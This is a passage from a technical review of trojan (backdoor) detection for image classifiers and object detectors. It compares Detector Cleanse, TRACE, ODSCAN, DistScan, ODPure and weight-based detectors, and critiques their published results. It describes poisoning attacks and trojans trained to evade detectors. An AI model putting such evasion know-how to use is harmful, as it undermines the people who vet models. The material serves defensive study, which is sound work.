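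One DFBScanner experiment comes closest to literal "data-free clustering". Yu and colleagues considered a defender who has downloaded many networks for the same task, a few of them trojaned, and has no labelled networks for setting a threshold. They compared each network's DFBScanner scores with those of all the others and flagged the outliers. On CIFAR-10, with 18 trojaned and 126 clean networks, this caught 17 of the trojaned ones and raised no false alarms. The choice of indicators may still have depended on labelled networks. The method also works only if most of the downloads are clean, and it can't be used on a single network because it needs others for comparison.

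## Object detectors and Detector Cleanse

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger for each label. For an object detector, the search must also determine which object in the picture the trigger acts on, where the trigger has to be, and what should happen to the object's box.

### Why one search per label is not enough

Hossain and Oates describe misclassification and evasion triggers in TrojAI's object detectors. Misclassification triggers change the class of a single box or of every box of a chosen class, while evasion triggers delete a single box or every box of a class. As in the composite attack on face recognition, the trigger may also be a combination of ordinary things, such as a person with an umbrella.

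*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces these effects, and the creation of false objects, to missing boxes and extra boxes. If a trigger turns a dog into a person, the dog's box disappears and a person's box appears in the same place. A defender can search for a trigger that adds a box by raising the score of a target label, but to search for one that removes a box, the defender has to guess which class it hides.

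The number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes. COCO, a common collection of photographs for object detection, has 80 classes and therefore 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of source and target class. Each pair also requires choosing an object and a position for the trigger. The network also evaluates many more boxes than it outputs. Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, starts with about 17,100 candidate boxes per picture and discards the weak and duplicate ones. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average to scan one object detector in TrojAI's tenth round, where the limit was ten minutes.

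In the paper that introduced Detector Cleanse, Chan and colleagues also adapted two other classifier methods to object detection, but both worked poorly. The first, STRIP, blends other pictures over an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger controls it. They averaged STRIP's score over all the boxes in a picture. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, it missed at least 30% of triggered images for each of their four attacks. One likely reason is that a trigger acting on one box hardly changes an average over many. The second method, one-pixel signatures, describes a network by its response to changes in single pixels. It classified 17 of 30 models correctly, while guessing would get about 15.

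### How Detector Cleanse tests an image

Detector Cleanse applies STRIP's idea to one bounding box at a time. The defender needs a small set of clean features, which are ordinary objects cropped from correctly labelled images. These images can come from a different dataset than the training data. Chan and colleagues got similar results with features from COCO and from VOC2007, the 20-class dataset they tested on.

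The object detector first processes the incoming image as usual and returns its boxes. For each box $b$, Detector Cleanse blends $N=100$ cut-outs into that region, one at a time, and records the new class probabilities. It then computes the average entropy

$$H(b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\,\log p_{n,c}$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ after blending in cut-out $n$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more classes. Detector Cleanse flags the image if any box has

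$$H(b) < m-\Delta \quad\text{or}\quad H(b) > m+\Delta$$

and returns the coordinates of that box to show where the trigger probably is. Here $m$ is the typical entropy of clean boxes and $\Delta$ is the permitted deviation.

Blending a cat into a picture of a car should lower the network's confidence in the label "car". But if a trigger produced the label, the confidence should stay high and the entropy of the network's prediction should be unusually low, because the trigger is a strong feature that works on almost any background. Chan and colleagues expect unusually high entropy when a trigger hides an object, because the trigger works against the object's own features and takes probability away from the correct class.

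Suppose a detector draws two boxes on an image, one around a real car and one labelled "person" that appears only because of a trigger. The table below illustrates this case with invented numbers, using three classes, two cut-outs and natural logarithms.

| Box | Probabilities with the first cut-out | Probabilities with the second cut-out | Entropies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real car | car 0.85, dog 0.10, person 0.05 | car 0.75, dog 0.20, person 0.05 | 0.52 and 0.69 | 0.60 |
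| false person | person 0.99, car 0.005, dog 0.005 | person 0.98, car 0.01, dog 0.01 | 0.06 and 0.11 | 0.09 |

With $m=0.51$ and $\Delta=0.3$, the permitted range is 0.21 to 0.81. The car passes, but the false person falls below the range, so Detector Cleanse flags the image. If a trigger partly hid a real person, that person might get probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which give an entropy of 1.08, above the range.

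### The published error rates

The defender has no triggered images to learn the range from, so Chan and colleagues estimate it from clean features alone. They assume that the entropy of clean boxes follows a normal distribution, set $m$ to its mean and set $\Delta$ to about two standard deviations. They estimated a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, although the published results use $m=0.51$.

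They tested 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC2007 images on Faster R-CNN for each attack. In the table, "missed" is the false acceptance rate, the share of triggered images that pass, and "false alarms" is the false rejection rate, the share of clean images that are rejected.

| Effect of the trigger | $\Delta$ | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| creates an object | 0.25 | 2.7% | 9.8% | 87.5% |
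| creates an object | 0.30 | 4.1% | 4.9% | 91.0% |
| creates an object | 0.35 | 6.3% | 2.4% | 91.3% |
| changes a nearby object | 0.25 | 4.9% | 10.1% | 85.0% |
| changes a nearby object | 0.30 | 6.2% | 5.2% | 88.6% |
| changes a nearby object | 0.35 | 7.5% | 2.3% | 90.2% |
| hides an object | 0.25 | 6.3% | 10.2% | 83.5% |
| hides an object | 0.30 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 87.3% |
| hides an object | 0.35 | 9.0% | 2.4% | 88.6% |

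A trigger that changes every object in the picture was the hardest to detect, with an accuracy of 82.6% at $\Delta=0.30$. Chan and colleagues attribute the misses partly to triggers that did not fully work. Some produced a box of the target class with low confidence, and others failed to weaken the detection of the object they were meant to hide.

Every accuracy in the table equals 100% minus the sum of the two error rates. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, it should be 100% minus their average. For the trigger that creates an object, at $\Delta=0.30$, that would be 95.5% instead of 91.0%. Alternatively, the accuracies may be correct and the error rates may be shares of all 1,000 images, in which case Detector Cleanse missed 8.2% of the triggered images and flagged 9.8% of the clean ones.

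The second reading fits the choice of threshold better. Under a normal distribution, about 4.6% of clean boxes fall more than two standard deviations from the mean. One such box is enough to flag an image, so an image with two clean boxes would raise a false alarm about 9% of the time, and a street scene with ten would raise one 37% of the time. This calculation treats the boxes as independent, which they aren't quite, but a range tuned on images with few objects will probably cause many more false alarms on crowded ones.

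### Cost, vanished boxes and a retest

A picture with ten boxes needs 1,000 blends. If each blend takes a separate run of the network, the check requires a thousand times as much computation as the detection it protects. That may be acceptable for photographs uploaded to a website, but it is hardly practical for video from a car.

Detector Cleanse is also limited to testing the boxes that the network returns. Its rule for hidden objects works only if a weakened box remains in the output. If the trigger removes the box completely, the method has nowhere to blend the cut-outs and no entropy to measure.

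Zhang and colleagues retested Detector Cleanse against seven attacks on three quite different object detectors (YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR). Its average AUROC for telling triggered images from clean ones was between 0.63 and 0.66, depending on the network and dataset. That is far worse than the original error rates suggest, though better than the four classifier defences they adapted, including STRIP. Surprisingly, it did best on an attack that hides objects (0.72 to 0.79) and worst on the one that changes every object (0.55 to 0.61). Perhaps many of the hidden objects left a weak box behind, or the trigger disturbed nearby boxes.

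Their other objection, that Detector Cleanse requires full knowledge of the attack, seems too strong, since the published rule sets its entropy range from clean features and flags values both below and above it. The rule does assume that every trigger pushes the entropy of some box out of that range.

TRACE avoids the vanished-box problem by adding an object to the picture. It pastes a stop sign, which is so distinctive that the network normally recognises it anywhere in an image, at many positions and records the network's confidence. Near a trigger that hides objects, the confidence drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger, the confidence recovers and the hidden object may reappear. For triggers that create objects, TRACE blends different backgrounds faintly over the whole picture. The network's confidence in real objects varies with the background, while its confidence in a trigger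 hardly changes. Its confidence in real stop signs is just as stable, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class and ignores those that match.

TRACE's average AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91. With the recommended settings of 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, it needs about 80 runs of the network per image, however many boxes there are. Zhang and colleagues also trained trojans to evade it and concluded that attackers must give up too much to do so. But one of these trojans reduced TRACE's AUROC to 0.58 and still hid its target 75% of the time, a result many attackers would accept.

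### From flagged images to a verdict on 144 models

Hossain and Oates used Detector Cleanse as a baseline for judging whole models. Their test set was 144 of TrojAI's object detectors, trained on COCO with two architectures.

| Method | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector Cleanse | 0.81 | 0.48 | 23,243 s |
| Weight-based method, 2022 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 2,164 s |
| Weight-based method, 2024 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 2,546 s |

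The reported margins of error for the first two AUROCs are 0.12 and 0.09, so the ranges overlap. In the 2024 paper by Hossain and Oates, the AUROC, cross-entropy and time for Detector Cleanse are identical to those from 2022, which suggests they did not rerun it.

Neither paper explains how Detector Cleanse, which tests individual images, was used to score whole models. One could run it on clean images and score each model by the share it flags. But clean images contain no trigger, so every flag would be a false alarm, and clean and trojaned models should produce similar numbers of false alarms. An AUROC of 0.81 would then mean that the trojans also disturbed predictions on clean images. This is possible, but Detector Cleanse wasn't designed to measure that effect.

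The other option is to run Detector Cleanse on triggered images. That gives it the attacker's trigger, which the weight-based method does not get and no buyer of a model would have. The result would also depend on which images the clean models received. If they got clean images and the trojaned models got triggered ones, a difference in results could come from the images as well as the models.

If the running time of 23,243 seconds covers all 144 models, each took about 161 seconds. At an assumed 20 runs of the network per second, that is enough for about 32 boxes with 100 blends each, or a handful of pictures. With so few, the score for each model would be very noisy. The AUROC of 0.81 is therefore weak evidence of how well Detector Cleanse does its intended job, and it is hard to say what the AUROC would have been with a better conversion rule.

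### Trigger inversion adapted to boxes

Hossain and Oates write that most detection methods for image classifiers are ineffective on object detectors, and Detector Cleanse was the only existing method they found for comparison. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) states more narrowly that many classifier defences degrade or fail when people apply them naively. TrojAI's results show how much adapting these defences matters. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the August 2022 object-detection round and 0.93 in the February 2023 round.

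Both results came from a team at Purdue University, whose method Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe in *ODSCAN*. It works in three stages:

1. Using a few clean images, ODSCAN picks the pairs of source and target class that look most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. For each pair, it stamps a candidate trigger near objects of the source class and adjusts it to raise the target label. At first it tries to change all the candidate boxes at once. After a few steps it keeps only the boxes that respond most, and it repeats this selection as the search goes on.
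3. It tests the finished triggers and decides whether any of them works well enough to indicate a trojan.

Selecting boxes solves a problem that Django, an earlier method from the same group, also addresses. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Django* that older inversion methods assume the trigger affects every example equally. In an object detector, most candidate boxes have nothing to do with the trigger, so trying to change them all misdirects the search. Django gives more weight to the boxes that respond strongly.

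The trigger's shape also matters, because an attacker can train the network to ignore patterns that merely resemble the trigger. A search that finds a rough blob instead of the correct triangle will then miss the trojan. ODSCAN therefore restricts the pattern to a polygon and adjusts the positions of its corners. Even so, the reconstructed triggers often work on only 50% to 70% of images. Clean object detectors also have patches that work on more than half of the images. The success rate alone cannot separate these natural triggers from planted ones, so ODSCAN also uses the network's confidence in the changed boxes.

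The Purdue team tested ODSCAN on 304 clean and 290 trojaned models from the two rounds. Its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six classifier scanners that the team had adapted. A scan took a few hundred seconds. According to slides on *ODSCAN*, it also did better than the meta-classifiers MNTD and ULP.

The 2023 round is stronger evidence because it mixed several datasets and architectures. ODSCAN came first in that round with an AUROC of 0.926, 21.4% ahead of the next team. The 2022 round had only two architectures and one dataset, which makes it easier for methods that learn from labelled models. ODSCAN scored 0.951 in that round, second to a customised version from the same group. Hossain and Oates seem to have used models from the 2022 round, so their 0.97 may not hold on a more varied collection.

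### Trojans that act on the whole scene

ODSCAN's success depends on the kind of trojan in TrojAI's models. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on three attacks that affect an entire image. One trigger changes every object to the target class, another makes all objects disappear, and the third fills the image with false boxes. ODSCAN flagged none of the 216 trojaned models.

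They give two reasons. ODSCAN looks for a particular source class and target class, but the first two attacks have no particular source class and the third has no particular target class. It also searches for a patch of one solid colour, so it cannot reconstruct a chessboard pattern. Increasing the search steps from 30 to 100 did not help. ODSCAN's developers might have found better settings, but they would still have had to change what the method looks for.

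Wang and colleagues also tested MIA, a method from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024). It works only on object detectors that, like Faster R-CNN, use one module to propose regions and another to classify them. MIA looks for disagreement between the two modules. On the attack that fills the picture with false boxes, it scored every trojaned model as less suspicious than every clean one, an AUROC of 0.00.

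Their own method, DistScan, does not look for a trigger. It runs the model on clean images and counts the predicted classes before the network removes duplicate boxes. In a clean model, the share of each class should be close to its share in the training data. Poisoning changes the labels from which the network learns those shares. If an attacker relabels thousands of objects as "person", the network will tend to predict more people even when no trigger is present. DistScan computes

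$$D=\tfrac12\sum_c B_c\log\frac{B_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c R_c\log\frac{R_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{B_c+R_c}{2}$$

where $B_c$ is the share of class $c$ among the predictions and $R_c$ is its share in the training data. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two lists of shares are identical. DistScan flags the model if $D$ is above a threshold.

On 216 trojaned and 72 clean models, its accuracy averaged 96.99%. In a second test with more attacks and architectures, the mean AUROC was 0.87 for DistScan, 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN.

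The first figure is probably optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the models they were testing, and DistScan is sensitive to its other settings. It ignores predictions with confidence below 0.0005, and raising this limit to 0.001 cut its accuracy on Faster R-CNN models for COCO from 95% to 68%. For Faster R-CNN it also needs cropped pictures of single objects, because whole photographs reduced accuracy to 68–78%.

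The defender doesn't need the model's weights but has to know how often each class occurred in the training data. A dishonest supplier could misreport these frequencies. An attacker might also be able to cancel the shift by adding clean pictures of other classes to the poisoned data.

### Removing the trigger from the image

Detector Cleanse flags an image but gives the operator no usable detections for it. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is meant to recover the correct boxes. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at each of three strengths. A diffusion model then restores the copies. The damage often destroys the trigger, and the restoration recovers the edges and textures of real objects more reliably than it recovers the trigger.

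The object detector runs on all 45 copies, and ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It keeps a group only if it contains a dense cluster of about ten boxes, and reports the most confident box in it. This removes false objects that appear in only a few copies, and can restore a hidden object if the detector finds it in enough of them.

The table shows the range of attack success rates across two object detectors and two image datasets, first for a chessboard trigger and then for a picture of a Poké Ball.

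| Effect of the trigger | Chessboard, before | Chessboard, after | Poké Ball, before | Poké Ball, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes objects' class | 88–95% | 2–17% | 91–96% | 20–46% |
| hides objects | 69–100% | 19–28% | 58–100% | 18–35% |
| creates an object | 65–100% | 0% | 97–100% | 7–29% |

Ordinary detection lost little accuracy with ODPure. In one model, the chessboard trigger reduced mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for object detectors, from 52.8% to 0.4%, and ODPure restored it to 52.0%. ZIP, a purification method for classifiers, reached only 30.6% on the same model.

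For triggers that change objects' class, using the Poké Ball raised the remaining attack success rate by 18 to 30 percentage points, though Zeng and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. The diffusion model has learned to restore realistic objects, so it can also restore a trigger that looks like one. Solid patches of one colour, such as white, were even harder to remove, although white squares are among the most common triggers in this research.

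Zeng and colleagues compare ODPure with Detector Cleanse and ODSCAN only by their features, without running the three on the same images. ODPure also does not determine whether the model is trojaned, and 45 diffusion restorations per picture are probably too slow for the self-driving cars they have in mind.

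## What the head-to-head comparisons show

Several research groups have run Neural Cleanse, ABS, Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) and activation clustering on the same image classifiers, usually to show that a new method is better. The fullest table is in the 2024 paper by Hossain and Oates on the later version of their weight-based detector. They compared this detector with seven older methods on 50 of their MNIST networks and on 100 networks from TrojAI's first round, which classify artificial traffic signs.

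| Method | MNIST, AUROC | MNIST, time | TrojAI, AUROC | TrojAI, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.78 | 1,346 s | 0.76 | 5,234 s |
| ABS | 0.82 | 1,565 s | 0.77 | 6,209 s |
| ULP | 0.85 | 2,514 s | 0.79 | 8,751 s |
| Activation clustering | 0.66 | 267 s | 0.59 | 1,278 s |
| TABOR | 0.76 | 3,127 s | 0.75 | 13,289 s |
| DL-TND | 0.79 | 3,267 s | 0.78 | 12,789 s |
| K-Arm | 0.91 | 541 s | 0.87 | 1,342 s |
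| Weight-based detector | 0.98 | 167 s | 0.96 | 809 s |

The weight-based detector ranks first on both sets, K-Arm second and activation clustering last. The other five have similar results, and TABOR's extra penalties do not improve on Neural Cleanse.

### Why the scores fall on TrojAI

Every method has a lower AUROC on TrojAI than on MNIST. Hossain and Oates give three main reasons. The TrojAI networks are much deeper, their triggers vary in kind, colour and size, and the attackers poisoned all five classes instead of only the zeros. They add that K-Arm was the only older method whose developers had worked with TrojAI models.

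Depth and variety are plausible reasons. Neural Cleanse has trouble reconstructing triggers in deep networks, ABS has more neurons to choose its ten candidates from, and ULP's few patterns have to cover all the triggers. Poisoning all the classes is less convincing, at least for Neural Cleanse and ABS. Both assume a trigger that works on every class, so such trojans should be easier for them to detect than a trojan trained only on zeros.

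The results in *TEN-GUARD*, the other 2024 paper by Hossain and Oates, help separate the three explanations. The paper adds 50 CIFAR-10 networks and splits the TrojAI results by architecture. The table gives AUROCs, with two values in each TrojAI cell, the first for the programme's test set and the second for its holdout set. Each set has 100 networks across the three architectures.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ULP | Activation clustering | K-Arm | TEN-GUARD |
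|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| TrojAI, ResNet50 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.81 | 0.57, 0.60 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.87 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet121 | 0.72, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.85 |
| TrojAI, Inception-v3 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.86 |

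The trojaned CIFAR-10 networks were deeper than the MNIST networks and had poisoned images in every class, though they all had the same white patch as the trigger. Neural Cleanse and ABS scored almost the same on both sets of networks. This suggests that poisoning several classes did little to lower their scores, and that the drop on TrojAI comes mainly from the varied triggers, the still deeper networks, or both.

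The drop also depends partly on the metric. For Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DL-TND, the weight-based paper reports slightly better cross-entropy on TrojAI than on MNIST (0.45 against 0.48 for Neural Cleanse) but slightly worse AUROC.

### DeBUGCN

*DeBUGCN* (2025) is by the same two authors and Akash Vartak. It turns the last layer of a network into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as the connections between them. Each node starts with a summary of its weights, such as their mean, minimum, maximum and a rough histogram. A graph convolutional network then updates each node's summary several times by combining it with the summaries of connected nodes. It averages the results over all nodes and classifies the graph as clean or trojaned. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the result, so the method doesn't need to sort the weights as Huster and colleagues did. Some variants add a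 second graph for the first convolutional layer.

The researchers tried 15 variants on each set of networks and reported the one with the best test accuracy. This overstates how well the method would do on new networks, because a defender has to choose a variant without knowing which of those networks have trojans. The last column of the table gives the test accuracy of the variant with the best training accuracy.

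| Networks | Test networks | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy of the best variant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trigger in a fixed place | 160 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, trigger in a random place | 160 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in a fixed place | 60 | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in a random place | 60 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| TrojAI, ResNet50 | 87 | 87.6% | 81.8% |
| TrojAI, DenseNet121 | 64 | 84.1% | 83.1% |
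| TrojAI, both architectures | 151 | 85.4% | 83.4% |

The choice hardly matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it lowers accuracy by almost 6 percentage points on the ResNet50 networks. The CIFAR-10 results are also odd because most variants were only 80% to 89% accurate on the training networks, well below their accuracy on the test networks. A classifier normally does better on the examples it learned from. Perhaps the training figure is an average over the whole training run, including the early stages.

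*DeBUGCN* reports that its method beat Neural Cleanse, ABS, ULP, activation clustering, TABOR, DL-TND and the 2024 weight-based detector, but shows their accuracies only as bars in a chart. The last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which Hossain and Oates reported 96% accuracy for the weight-based detector on networks from the same TrojAI round. DeBUGCN was right for 85.4% of the TrojAI networks, so the weight-based detector must have scored more than 10 points lower than in the earlier paper. The two test sets do differ, since *DeBUGCN* left out Inception-v3 and used its own split.

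### How much 50 networks can settle

Hossain and Oates give a 95% confidence interval for each accuracy. If a method is right for a share $a$ of $n$ networks, the interval extends on either side of $a$ by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 0.78 on 50 networks has a margin of error of ±0.11, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.89. The margin for an AUROC of 0.78 is similar, about ±0.13 by a standard approximation if half of the 50 networks are trojaned.

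Many of the rankings are therefore uncertain. On MNIST, Neural Cleanse was 77% accurate, ABS 81% and ULP 84%, and the gap between the lowest and highest is only three or four networks. Chance could easily produce these differences, as well as the one between K-Arm (91%) and the weight-based detector (97%). The weight-based detector's lead over Neural Cleanse is too large to be chance. On the 100 TrojAI networks, the differences are large enough to rank activation clustering (60%) below the rest and the weight-based detector (96%) above K-Arm (86%), but Neural Cleanse, ABS and ULP are within two points of each other.

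These estimates treat the results of two methods as independent. Because the methods ran on the same networks, counting the networks on which two methods disagree would be more informative than comparing their totals.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of networks tested. A single run on 50 networks can only produce an even percentage, so 77% and 81% must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of networks. On TrojAI, the printed intervals are wider than the formula gives for 100 networks. For K-Arm, for example, the interval is ±0.12 instead of ±0.07. That width would fit about 32 networks, which is roughly the number of each architecture in the test set.

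In all three of their papers, Hossain and Oates treat their method's narrow confidence interval as evidence that it is more robust. But for a fixed number of networks, the interval's width depends only on the accuracy and shrinks as the accuracy approaches 100%, so a narrow interval is no evidence of robustness beyond the accuracy itself.

### The same baseline in different papers

The three papers describe the same MNIST experiment, with 450 networks, the same white patch on images of zeros and identical average accuracies. Hossain and Oates published the scores and running times of Neural Cleanse, ABS, ULP and activation clustering in 2022, and the weight-based paper of 2024 repeats them. *TEN-GUARD* gives the same running times to the second, but different scores. In the table below, the first value in each cell is from *TEN-GUARD* and the second is from the weight-based paper. Both papers'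 TrojAI results are for the same 100 test networks.

| Method | MNIST, AUROC | MNIST, time | TrojAI, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.83, 0.78 | 1,346 s, 1,346 s | 2,117 s, 5,234 s |
| ABS | 0.83, 0.82 | 1,565 s, 1,565 s | 2,234 s, 6,209 s |
| ULP | 0.88, 0.85 | 2,514 s, 2,514 s | 3,678 s, 8,751 s |
| Activation clustering | 0.65, 0.66 | 267 s, 267 s | 342 s, 1,278 s |
| K-Arm | 0.92, 0.91 | 1,463 s, 541 s | 2,157 s, 1,342 s |

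A change in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83 is well within the uncertainty for 50 networks, and Neural Cleanse gives different results from different random starts. The identical times are harder to explain when the scores changed, unless the researchers copied the times from one paper to the next. The papers also describe the networks differently. The weight-based paper calls them LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, whereas *TEN-GUARD* says they have the architecture that Wang and colleagues used for Neural Cleanse.

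Reported scanning times differ enough between papers to change which detector appears faster. On TrojAI, K-Arm is slightly slower than Neural Cleanse in *TEN-GUARD* but nearly four times as fast in the weight-based paper. The second result agrees better with Reese and colleagues, who report that K-Arm cuts the scanning time of ABS and Neural Cleanse by 62% to 99%.

Results from different research groups can be further apart. On TrojAI's first round, Hossain and Oates report an AUROC of 0.79 for ULP, while Shen and colleagues report 0.59. That difference is as large as the gap between ULP and the winning method in the main comparison. It may be partly because Hossain and Oates trained ULP's patterns on 1,000 networks, twice as many as Shen and colleagues.

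### Labelled networks and running times

The weight-based detector was trained on 400 labelled MNIST networks before the test. About half of them contained the same trojan as the trojaned test networks, with the same patch, corner, source class and target, so the detector only had to recognise that trojan again. ULP had the same advantage, but Neural Cleanse and ABS had to find the trojan without any prior information about it. On TrojAI's networks, the version trained on MNIST had an AUROC of only 0.66, below that of Neural Cleanse in the main table.

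A defender may well have a collection of similar networks, and then it makes sense to use a method that learns from them. But the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a defender who has only the suspect network and a few clean images.

The running times in *TEN-GUARD* are also hard to interpret. They cover the decisions about all the networks in a dataset, which could mean the 50 test networks or all 450. Neural Cleanse would have taken 27 seconds per MNIST network in the first case and 3 seconds in the second. The first figure is closer to the 57 seconds that Xu and colleagues measured.

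ULP's 2,514 seconds are probably mostly training time, and ULP would be one of the fastest methods in the table if the times covered only testing. The weight-based detector's 167 seconds cannot include training the 400 labelled networks, which would take 80 minutes even at the 12 seconds per network that Xu and colleagues needed on MNIST.

*DeBUGCN* reports times on MNIST of 321 seconds for its own method, 612 for activation clustering, 1,634 for ABS, 1,702 for Neural Cleanse and 3,292 for ULP. It uses 160 test networks instead of 50. If the times cover only those 160, Neural Cleanse took about 11 seconds per network. The 321 seconds exclude the time spent training the 640 networks that DeBUGCN learned from.

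### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A larger test, run by people who were not promoting a detector of their own, ranked the detectors differently. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues ran it as a competition in 2022 and describe it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, trained on four image datasets and split equally into training, validation and test sets. The trojans were universal and used either a patch or a pattern blended over the whole image.

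The organisers deliberately made the trojaned networks hard to detect. They made them by fine-tuning clean networks, with penalties that kept each trojaned network similar to clean ones. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger. For the final round, they made 1,000 MNIST networks with a method that one of the teams had developed to evade detectors.

| Task | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD | Best team |
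|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting trojans (AUROC) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Detecting trojans in the final round (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Naming the target label (accuracy) | 56% | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| Locating the trigger (overlap with the true mask) | 7% | not run | 6% | 28% |

Neural Cleanse was clearly better than ABS here, because with 1,000 test networks the uncertainty of an AUROC near 0.74 is only about ±0.03. But in every MNIST comparison by Hossain and Oates, ABS matched Neural Cleanse or did slightly better.

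Neural Cleanse also found the target label in more than half of the trojaned networks, even though they were designed to hide it. Guessing would succeed in at most one in ten, since each network had at least ten classes. For this task, Neural Cleanse only had to pick the most suspicious label in a network known to be trojaned, not decide whether that label was suspicious enough to raise an alarm.

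The competition's baselines may not have been at their best. Co-organiser Mantas Mazeika, replying to amsqr (2022) in the competition forum thread *Baseline scores*, said the organisers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to their networks. They had not yet asked the original authors to check either one.

The winning scores need the same caution as those of the weight-based detector, because the team that won the detection track also trained on labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks. The team computed simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained a simple model on them. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find, which is encouraging for defenders who can obtain similar labelled networks. Trigger inversion also did much better than the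 baselines suggest. A team that combined K-Arm with another inversion method named the target label correctly in 96% of networks.

Neural Cleanse scored 0.74 on these evasive trojans and, surprisingly, only 0.78 on the ordinary white squares of Hossain and Oates. In its original paper, Neural Cleanse easily detected a white square of the same size on MNIST, although with only one trojaned network. The most likely explanation is that the trojans of Hossain and Oates were trained only on zeros and often did not work on the other digits, which Neural Cleanse requires them to do.

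### Rerunning the original code

Qiu and colleagues ran the published code of Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on attacks that each method was designed to detect. For ABS, they trained VGG16 and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and varied the share of poisoned training images. When 11% of the images were poisoned, the attacker's trigger worked more than 99% of the time, but none of the triggers that ABS reconstructed reached the 88% success rate at which its code reports a trojan. They worked about as well as those it reconstructed from clean networks.

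The ABS paper reported much higher success rates, but it gives only one score for its three poisoning rates. Qiu and colleagues suspect it is the best of the three. They think heavy poisoning concentrates the trojan in a few neurons, as ABS requires, while lighter poisoning spreads it out. Hossain and Oates poisoned all the zeros, about a tenth of MNIST, which may be why ABS did not do better on their networks.

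In another test, Qiu and colleagues poisoned half of the data but kept every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean network. The trigger still worked almost every time. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the best trigger that ABS reconstructed worked on 56% of images for the trojaned network and 58% for the clean one. The other three pairs of networks were just as close.

The results for MNTD show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still give useless verdicts. The threshold was the median score of the training networks, since a defender would have to set it from those. On new networks, all ten meta-classifiers had an accuracy between 50% and 53%. These test networks had learned from more data than the training networks, and both clean and trojaned ones scored far higher. In one case the threshold was −4.69, while the median score of the test networks was 15.70.

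The score also rose with the length of training. When the clean test networks trained for eight passes through the data instead of four, the AUROC for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 fell almost to 0.5. The AUROC was 0.13 in a test where clean VGG11 networks trained for 100 passes and trojaned ones for 50. The meta-classifier was mostly detecting how thoroughly a network had been trained. Hossain and Oates did not vary the training recipe this way, so their results don't show whether their own detectors have the same weakness.

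Qiu and colleagues rank Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three. This is a little surprising given its failures in their own tests on deep networks. The ranking seems to be based more on its performance on simpler ones.

In their 2025 tests, Yang et al. and Jia et al. also reran some of these baselines and got similarly poor results on unfamiliar architectures and training recipes, though neither group tested all four.

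### Trigger inversion over the whole TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. They list 17 rounds in which it worked acceptably, more than half. This count is slightly high because it includes two rounds on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for which the method they describe does not reconstruct a trigger. The table shows the AUROCs for image classifiers, by team.

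| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

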